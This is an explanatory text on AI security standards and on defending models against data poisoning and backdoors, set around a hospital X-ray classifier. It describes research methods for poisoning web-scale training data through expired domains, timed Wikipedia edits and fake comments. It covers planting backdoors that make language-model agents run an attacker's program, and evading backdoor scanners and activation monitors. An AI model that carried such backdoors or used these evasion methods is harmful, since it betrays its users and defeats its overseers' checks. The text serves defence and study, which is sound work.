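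In November 2026 NIST published a draft of a new taxonomy of attacks, open for comment until 18 December. It focuses on agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending e-mails or running programs. A hospital that lets a language model act on its patient records should therefore consult the draft as well as the earlier list of six attacker capabilities.

### An attempt to count the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such documents leave out. Five researchers read three of them line by line, and four industry experts checked the findings. The three documents were NIST's framework; the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator; and ALTAI, the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI.

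Madhavan and colleagues looked for "security concerns", which they define as recommendations or policies that could compromise security if someone implemented them as written. Each researcher first worked alone, and the group then dropped any concern it could not agree on. They rated how likely each remaining concern was to cause trouble, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), and how severe the trouble would be, from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). They also sorted the concerns by cause, such as processes with missing instructions or controls that nobody could enforce.

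Madhavan and colleagues found 136 concerns. By their assessment, NIST's framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the UK toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved. They kept all three figures in their July 2025 revision.

The researchers mostly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90 for each document (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is good evidence that trained readers find the same gaps in the same text. But the audit scored only the texts and didn't test attacks on systems whose owners followed them. A company that uses NIST's framework may have filled a gap with good engineering, and another may have ignored a passage that the researchers thought was fine. The likelihood ratings are also expert judgements, so a hospital can't use the percentages to work out how much more often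 it will suffer an attack if it relies on one document instead of another.

One of the metrics needs particular caution. The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of the total risk that comes from one category of cause:

score of a category = (sum of the risk scores in that category) ÷ (sum of all risk scores)

These shares add up to 1, so their average is always 0.25 with four categories and 0.33 with three, whatever the document contains. Madhavan and colleagues report an average of 0.25 for NIST's framework and the UK toolkit and 0.33 for ALTAI, and cite these figures as evidence that weak guidance and under-defined processes are major causes of risk. If they averaged over the categories, the figures reflect only the number of categories.

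Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as strict security standards, since the toolkit protects people's data rights and ALTAI promotes trustworthy AI. They assess both on security because many organisations use them as rough guides to it, which seems reasonable. A hospital that relied on a data protection toolkit to keep its classifier safe from doctored scans would have a real gap in its defences, but that would be the hospital's mistake rather than a flaw in the toolkit.

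The audit did not cover ISO/IEC 42001, and it came before ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft, so its percentages don't apply to any of them.

### The European draft

Madhavan and colleagues conclude that AI frameworks need more specific and enforceable security controls. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* comes closest to providing them of the documents in the table.

The two European standards bodies wrote this standard to support Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, such as AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product or that decides who gets credit. These systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality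 attacks and model flaws. Confidentiality attacks include model inversion, membership inference and model extraction. The article doesn't prescribe particular defences or a required level of resistance.

CEN-CENELEC pair each of the five threats with each of the five aims, which gives 25 subsections of measures. For poisoned X-rays, the hospital's measures might look like this:

| Aim | Possible measure at the hospital | Type |
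|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Let only four people write to the image archive | Management control |
| Detect | Run software that flags images with suspicious labels | Technical defence |
| Respond | Stop the training and withdraw the affected model | Management control |
| Resolve | Remove the altered images and train the model again | Both |
| Control | Have a radiologist read every scan marked "clear" | Management control |

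CEN-CENELEC use "control" more narrowly here than ISO/IEC 27001 does, to mean a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. Management controls fill much of this table, but they could contribute much less to the subsection on preventing adversarial examples.

Measures for generative AI get less coverage, in one subsection of less than two pages that has no separate headings for the five aims. Measures against prompt injection presumably belong there, although CEN-CENELEC define the attack as carefully as any other.

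The draft also has a mandatory annex on AI-specific assets. This should help with the problem OWASP found in ISO/IEC 27001, where an organisation can overlook its training data because nobody listed it as an asset.

**Testing.** Providers must test for resistance to poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, and for flaws in the model or algorithm that an attacker could exploit. Separate subsections cover red-team testing, in which people attack the system on its owner's behalf, and the events in a system's life that trigger a test. For adversarial examples, CEN-CENELEC cover the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and the assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions can change the result, because a classifier that withstands a black-box attacker may fail against a white-box one.

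The testing clause ends with acceptance criteria, which determine whether a system has passed. CEN-CENELEC promise objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the subsection on acceptance criteria starts on the same page as four other headings, so there is hardly room for a numerical threshold for every attack on every kind of high-risk system. Providers will probably have to set their own thresholds and could choose easy ones, just as the hospital could when it set its own security objectives under ISO/IEC 27001. The difference is that the draft requires documentation of the tests, so a competent reader of the file could see how easy the thresholds were.

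**Exceptions.** CEN-CENELEC state that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible and that their measures do not guarantee protection against every possible attack. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft seems to need this rule, because nobody yet knows how to make a classifier both accurate and resistant to doctored images. The provider of the X-ray classifier, for example, might explain that its model fails against an attacker who has the parameters, and that a radiologist therefore reads each scan.

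The same rule could excuse a provider from using an effective defence, such as differential privacy, that is expensive or reduces accuracy. How often this happens will depend on who reads the justifications and whether they know enough to reject a bad one.

The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so someone with a stolen password could still obtain the parameters of a classifier that had passed every test. CEN-CENELEC recommend that organisations include AI in their information-security management system, but only in the same optional annex as the AI management system. A provider could therefore conform to the draft without having either system.

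Article 17 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A separate draft standard covers that duty, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

### When the European rules will apply

DIN, Germany's national standards body, took comments on prEN 18282 until 15 July 2026 (DIN, 2026). Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, and the text may change before then.

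prEN 18282 will have its full legal effect only once it has been published and then listed in the Official Journal of the EU. The European Ombudsman explains that, since 1985, EU product laws have often set only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. A provider that follows a listed standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Official Journal does not yet list prEN 18282, so a provider that tests its classifier against the draft today may learn a lot from the results but does not gain this presumption.

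The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet either. According to Dhiman, they were due to apply in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. If the X-ray classifier counts as a medical device, the later date probably applies, which is almost nineteen months after the standard's planned publication.

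A hospital's duties also depend on who made the classifier. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or commissions it, and puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that trains a classifier and uses it under its own name is therefore a provider and would have to run the tests itself. A hospital that buys one is a deployer and relies on the supplier's tests. Until the duties apply, the buyer can write its own requirements into the purchase contract: which attacks the supplier must try, how much the attacker is assumed to know, how accurate the classifier must remain, and when the supplier must repeat the tests.

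## Keeping poisoned data out of the training set

How well management controls keep out poisoned data depends mainly on whether the organisation knows who can contribute data. A hospital can list the few people allowed to add to its image archive, but a developer training a language model on web pages cannot identify everyone who might write one. Data suppliers, hired labellers, users who send corrections and developers who publish pre-trained models fall between these extremes.

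### Records made in-house

The hospital takes its own X-rays, so it can control each step from the scanner to the training run. Restricting write access and comparing hashes before training protect the images from most outsiders. The remaining risk is tampering by people who have permission to change the images.

Change approval limits what those people can do, because nobody can approve a change they proposed. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes to the material that shapes an AI agent's behaviour, and the same rule suits an image archive. If the data manager wants to relabel 300 scans, a radiologist who had no part in the request checks them first, which takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds a scan. A dishonest data manager would then need an accomplice, or changes subtle enough to get past the radiologist.

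The access list has to cover programs as well as people. OWASP warns that outside software, such as training frameworks and data-processing libraries, often runs in the same environment as the training data. A malicious library could alter the images as it loads them, after the engineer has checked the hash. The hospital can reduce this risk by approving each version of each library before anyone installs it, and by training models in a separate, more tightly guarded environment.

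With these controls in place, poisoning the archive becomes a kind of insider fraud. Hospitals already manage a similar risk with controlled drugs.

### Bought data and hired labellers

Suppose the hospital buys 40,000 labelled scans from a data company. The hospital can check the company's references and require a record of where each scan came from and who labelled it. These provenance records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If one labeller turns out to be dishonest, the hospital can remove the 900 scans she handled and keep the rest. But the company writes the records itself, so they are weak evidence that the company is honest.

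The hospital can also check the scans. If a fraction p of them have the wrong label and radiologists check n scans chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong label is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the company mislabelled 1% of the scans, a check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If an attacker changed only 40 labels, or 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. Even if the check finds one, the radiologists might take a single wrong label for an honest mistake.

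Checking labels also does not detect clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. To guard against it, the hospital has to rely on its judgement of the supplier or on software that looks for poisoned images.

### Downloaded models

The hospital could save time and money by downloading a model already trained on general images and training it further on its own scans. A backdoor in the downloaded model would bypass every control on the hospital's archive.

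Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key released these files and that nobody has changed them since. OWASP points out that a change to any of a model's files, including its settings and the code that runs it, could make it misbehave, so the signature has to cover them all. OWASP also advises developers to record a hash of the approved parameters after training and check the parameters against it before each deployment.

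A valid signature shows that the hospital has the files the publisher released. The signature would still be valid if the publisher had planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

Ordinary acceptance tests may not reveal that a model was trained on poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained language models on either clean or poisoned text. On general tests, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

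The hospital can still choose its publisher carefully. A company that has signed a contract and has a reputation to lose is less risky than an anonymous account on a model-sharing site. But even an honest publisher may not know what was in its training data, especially if it collected the data from the web.

### Corrections from users

Some models keep learning from outsiders after release. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the messages came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, so learning was not the only cause.

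Google's Gmail filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Spammers have tried to exploit this by marking large amounts of their own spam as "not spam", so that the filter would let similar messages through.

People upload suspicious files to the VirusTotal service, and antivirus companies use the files to improve their detectors. In 2020 somebody uploaded many mutated copies of one ransomware program in a short time. Some of the copies could not run, but detectors still classed them as that ransomware. A detector trained on them might learn to recognise the ransomware by meaningless features. This case is weaker evidence than the other two because it is unclear whether any detector got worse.

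In all three cases, a company had decided to let strangers supply training data. Microsoft could have reviewed the conversations before Tay learned from them. Google has less freedom because spammers keep changing their messages, and a filter that stopped learning would soon miss many of them.

The hospital faces the same choice if it rents its classifier to 20 clinics and gives them a button to report wrong results. It could let the classifier learn from each report immediately, but OWASP notes that continuous training puts training data in the live system, so the hospital would have to protect it there too. Or it could collect the reports for three months, have a radiologist review them, and accept no more than 5% of the total from any one clinic. A dishonest clinic could then do little damage, and the hospital could return to the classifier's previous version if something went wrong. But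 the classifier might keep misreading images from a new scanner for up to three months.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Developers of large language models and image models collect much of their training data from the web. For a long time, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this.

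One way to poison a training set is to buy expired domain names. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of captions and web addresses, and users have to download the images from those addresses. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, somebody else can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

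Carlini and colleagues tested whether this would be enough by replacing images in their own copy of the dataset. When they altered 1,000 images, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture in the way they intended 60% of the time. However, they picked images with suitable captions and budgeted $1,000 for the domains, so $60 might not cover this attack.

They also bought some of the expired domains and watched who requested images from them. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, but they answered the requests only with error messages.

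The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before someone copies it. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a training set. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia was making on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software saved articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would save a given article. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from Wikipedia soon afterwards. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale. For the 35 other languages they studied,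 the median estimate was 8.2%.

To find out whether anyone had already used the first attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both their owner and their images since the dataset came out. They found none in LAION-400M. In an older dataset they found one, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. These results are reassuring for the period up to August 2022, when they made their last copy of LAION-400M, but the search did not cover later years.

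### Which of the fixes are procedural

To stop the first attack, the people who maintain a dataset can publish a hash of every image, and those who download it can discard any image that doesn't match. The hospital makes the same check on its archive, and the maintainers of six datasets adopted it after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The check catches every swapped image, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A developer who checked strictly would lose the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably just been resized or saved in another format. This may be why some later datasets were released without hashes.

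The fixes for the second attack are procedural, and Wikipedia would have to carry them out. It could save the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to make an edit. Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles if the attacker didn't keep restoring the edit. Or Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made during that time. By their estimate, volunteers undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither procedure helps if the moderators don't recognise an edit as malicious.

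A developer could use only text that appears in two successive snapshots, which would give some of the same protection without waiting for Wikipedia to act. An attacker would have to time two edits instead of one, but the developer would lose the newest articles.

The rest of the web has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators watching over all of it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, but they leave general solutions to future work.

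### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged the assumption that large models are safer from poisoning. Researchers had measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, and 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, but the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500. The team trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of clean text and running each set-up three times.

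Souly and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever it read a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They measured the effect using perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

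The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest model.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This matters for supplier controls because developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, which an attacker might infiltrate.

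The study has important limits. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is only a nuisance, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more harmful backdoors harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start of training would survive the further training that commercial models go through. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

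### Why reading a sample doesn't help

Suppose a developer has 200 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and pays people to read some of them at random. The formula for the mislabelled scans gives these results, with one minute allowed for each document:

| Documents read | Chance of seeing at least one poisoned document | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 170 hours |
| 100,000 | 12% | 1,700 hours |
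| 555,000 | 50% | 9,300 hours |
| 2.4 million | 95% | 40,000 hours |

Forty thousand hours is about 20 years of full-time work for one person, and the reader would still have to recognise the document as poisoned. A fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples is much easier to check, because one person could read it all in about 83 hours. The developer can also require a second person to approve the set, and lock the file afterwards. Management controls can therefore protect fine-tuning data far better than text from the web, though a reader may still miss a poisoned example that looks harmless.

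Software can search all 200 million documents, but it must let very few poisoned ones through. If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into the collection and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain.

### Getting a comment into the training data

Anthropic argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents they need than by the difficulty of getting any document into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

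Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how hard this is for public comments, such as those under a blog post. They didn't post anything on real sites. They put fake comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the publicly available software that prepares data for the OLMo language models. They then multiplied three figures:

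- 3.4% of the pages had comments
- 71.9% of the fake comments were still there after the software extracted the text
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for language and quality

An attacker would succeed on about 0.13% of the pages tried. Getting 250 poisoned documents into the training set would therefore require trying about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,500 would have comments. A program could post that many comments, but Graf and colleagues acknowledge that real sites may block such programs, and that large AI companies may collect and filter pages differently. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's sites, didn't work because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

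The gibberish from the 250-document study might not get through every pipeline either. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims written in normal prose.

### Do poisoned documents still matter after further training?

Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour in agents that type commands into a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's site. Both teams then trained their models further on clean data.

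| Study | Largest model | Poison | Intended effect | Result in that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Worked; not tested after realistic further training |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Preference for one company | Up 19.0 percentage points before further training, 2.6 after |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 documents | Malicious command when a file path contains "anthropic" | 92.7% of prompts after further training |
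| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | The same amount | Malicious command after a rare string of symbols | 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 2,500 documents | Malicious command after the rare string | 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, which gives higher percentages than a single attempt would. They consider this fair because an attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

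The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple backdoor and may not be enough for other attacks. Even ten times as many barely worked for the malicious command. At the rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to plant 500,000 documents through comments. The file-path trigger worked much better, but Hu and colleagues tested it only at the highest dose, so it might need far fewer documents than they used.

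The two 2026 studies also found opposite effects of model size. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the effect after further training, while in Hu and colleagues' they kept more. One possible reason is that ordinary training examples include many questions about products and companies, which could weaken a planted preference, but hardly any that contain the backdoor's trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association. Their largest model is small by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

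The wording of the poisoned text also mattered. Example conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger mostly failed, with a success rate of 3.2% for the file-path trigger. Ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair, had a success rate of 92.7%. Such documents are also harder to filter out because they have no suspicious format to search for.

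### What provenance can do for web data

A developer that records where each document came from can give less weight to sources that anyone can write to. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, treating pages that accept posts without a login as riskier, and comparing copies of a page over time to flag new text from users. Removing comments looks like a good first step because it would affect few pages, since only 3.4% had any. It wouldn't stop an attacker who set up new websites, so the developer would also have to be wary of unknown domains. Some of those domains belong to small clubs and local newspapers, and the model would then learn less from their text.

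The hospital cannot do any of this for a language model it buys. It can ask whether the supplier keeps such records and how the supplier treats text that anyone can post, but the answers will be hard to check. The hospital has more control over what the model may do. Hu and colleagues consider limiting an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, and recommend restricted permissions and human approval for risky commands. A model that drafts X-ray reports for a doctor does not need to run commands, so the hospital can withhold that permission whether or not the training data was clean.

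## Detecting and withstanding poisoned data and backdoors

Some poisoned data will get past any controls on people and suppliers. Engineers then have to find it, remove its effects, or train models that give the right answer despite it. How well they can do this depends largely on whether the attack lowers the model's overall accuracy.

### Attacks that lower accuracy, and attacks that don't

Availability poisoning makes the whole model so much worse that its owner has to stop using it. An attacker can do this by flipping labels, though this may require altering a large share of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that the damage usually shows in routine performance figures. Suppose the hospital retrains its X-ray classifier every quarter, and its accuracy falls from 94% to 81%. A rule against deploying any version that scores more than two percentage points below the last one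 would block the poisoned model.

This rule is a management control, and it is enough if the test scans are clean. If they come from the same archive as the training scans, the attacker may have relabelled some of them too. The hospital should keep a separate test set that radiologists have checked and very few people can change.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers only on a few chosen inputs, so it hardly affects average accuracy. If an attacker makes a hospital's classifier fail on every patient with a pacemaker, and 1% of patients have one, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The hospital could measure accuracy separately for each group of patients, but it would have to think of the right group. Targeting a small group also takes few poisoned examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in some settings, no defence can stop this kind of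 attack.

A backdoor may leave a model's measured accuracy unchanged. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), small language models with a working backdoor agreed with nearly every wrong answer a user suggested after the phrase "Quartz ledger:". They still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as before.

### Searching the training data

If the hospital has the training images, engineers can look for the poisoned ones and delete them, which researchers call sanitisation. An early method for spam filters trained the filter with and without each message, and rejected any message that lowered accuracy. This method doesn't catch backdoors, because they leave accuracy intact.

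Outlier removal relies on poisoned images being unusual. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called activations, before it assigns a label. Engineers run every training image through the network, record the activations, and delete images whose activations are far from the average for their label.

Activation clustering is a method for finding groups of unusual images. Suppose 20,000 images have the label "clear", but 400 of them show pneumonia and have a white square that an attacker added in the corner. The classifier learns to recognise the 19,600 correctly labelled images by their healthy lungs and the other 400 by the square, so the two groups produce different activations. An algorithm that splits the images into two clusters by their activations would put most of the 400 together, and a radiologist who looked at a few of them would see that they were mislabelled.

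A set of only 20 poisoned images might not form a visible cluster, and Vassilev and colleagues confirm that sanitisation works less well against small, stealthy attacks. They also cite experiments on malware detectors in which activation clustering failed against clean-label backdoors.

More fundamentally, a trigger may be no different from an ordinary feature of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. The trained model tended to label anything with a hat as a cat. A cat in a hat is unusual, but the label is correct, so it isn't clear that a filter should delete the picture. Some triggers exist without any attacker. For example, a model trained on unaltered data could label a whole photograph "tennis ball" if a tennis ball were added to it.

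Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect backdoors without assuming something about the data or the attack. They describe the assumptions behind several families of defences, and how each can fail:

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples have unusual activations | Outlier removal, activation clustering | An attacker who knows the defence makes the activations overlap |
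| The trigger is small or has a known shape | Trigger reconstruction | The attacker uses a larger, natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Removing examples that don't help with the rest | Clean-label examples do help |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Voting by models trained on separate data | Accuracy also depends on rare features |

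They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly k such examples are in the training set. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A white square is a strong feature because adding a few more examples containing it greatly increases the model's confidence in the label "clear". Khaddaj and colleagues first estimated feature strength by training 100,000 models on random halves of a small dataset, then developed an approximation that needs less computation. Their algorithm deletes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks.

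Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some other feature is stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better backdoor, and a defence has no reason to prefer deleting the trigger. This seems right for security, but it could do harm in a hospital. Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, since each extra picture helps the model a lot. A rare disease with a distinctive appearance might be just as strong, so a radiologist should look at the flagged scans before anyone deletes them.

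### Inspecting a finished model

A hospital that downloads a model usually can't see the training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. One approach, introduced by Neural Cleanse, is to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. Most labels need a pattern that covers much of the image, so a label that needs only a small square probably has a backdoor. The comparison works best with many labels, so it would be less reliable for a classifier that only outputs "pneumonia" or "clear".

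Trigger reconstruction works less well on triggers that aren't small, fixed patterns. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to reconstruct triggers from one image classifier, and 100 people then used the reconstructions to try to pick the true trigger from eight options. With the second-placed entry, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture applied to the whole image, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

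That entry came out of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors launched in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares trigger reconstruction with weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. Weight analysis is faster and works best on small models when it can learn from models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger reconstruction needs more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

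The detectors often depended too closely on the models used to develop them. Reese and colleagues found that many were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the parameters at each step. They also describe false positives, where a detector flags a clean model, as a persistent challenge. One reason is that models develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts, like the tennis ball. If most of the hospital's pneumonia scans came from a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner, the classifier might learn to look for the mark. A detector that flagged this classifier would have found a real weakness, even though no attacker had planted it.

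Detectors may also miss backdoors that work only some of the time. An attacker might accept a low success rate, because a backdoor that works on 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. The programme's evaluators tested detectors on such weak backdoors, using a score that is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. On question-answering models, the median score fell by less than 0.05. On large language models, the evaluators tested four detectors that had scored 1 against strong backdoors. Their scores on 12 models with weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a perfect score from a single test set.

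### Scanners for language models

Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers that are a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a fixed phrase, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions others spread over a whole conversation. In one attack, fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger, so a buyer who tested the model before adapting it would not find the backdoor.

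In February 2026 Microsoft published a way to narrow the search. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format. A backdoored model often replies with fragments of the poisoned examples, which may include the trigger.
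2. It picks out suspicious pieces of text from these replies.
3. It tests each piece in a prompt. A real trigger tends to hold the model's attention whatever the rest of the prompt says, and to make the output much less random.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate for the scanner. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is promising, but 13 models are too few to establish the false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of no false alarms among 13 models.

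The false-positive rate matters most to anyone who scans many models. Suppose a model-sharing site has 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. At the reported detection rate, the scanner would find about nine of the ten. If the false-positive rate were 1%, it would also flag about 100 clean models, and someone would have to investigate them all.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs access to the model's parameters, so a customer who only rents a model can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

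Defenders can also monitor a model's activations while it runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers trained on activations scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, at predicting when test models were about to misbehave. But an attacker who knows about the monitor could train the backdoor to avoid it.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

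Someone who controls the whole training process can hide a backdoor much better than someone who can only add data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a dishonest trainer could deliver a classifier that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. With a secret key, the trainer can slightly alter any input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm wouldn't rule this out, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the algorithm's random numbers.

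This result relies on cryptography, so a buyer with unlimited computing power might still detect the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs a backdoor that even such a buyer couldn't detect, despite being able to read every parameter. According to the paper, the 2022 work didn't show that the key makes an attack easier than an ordinary search for adversarial examples. In the new construction, the key provably gives a very large advantage.

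These results are theoretical, and some related methods that cover language models remain far from practical. The results still limit the assurance that any scanner can provide. If the hospital has a serious reason to distrust a supplier, it should buy from someone else, even if a scan comes back clean.

### Removing a backdoor

If the hospital trained the classifier itself, it can delete the poisoned images and train again. Finding them is easier once someone has noticed an attack, because engineers can then use poison forensics. They start from a scan that the classifier misread because of the attack and trace the error back to the training images responsible. This only works if the hospital kept the training data. Provenance records may then show who supplied the images.

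Engineers can try to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model by deleting the parameters that seem to be involved or by training the model further on clean data. Reese and colleagues say that these methods can reduce the threat, but that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. Microsoft points to experiments at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

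A backdoor can be hard to remove because it can share components with the model's normal abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with a trigger that makes them switch languages. They identified the ten attention heads (a type of model component) that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the choice of language in general. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. Deleting the shared heads would probably damage the model's ordinary use of language.

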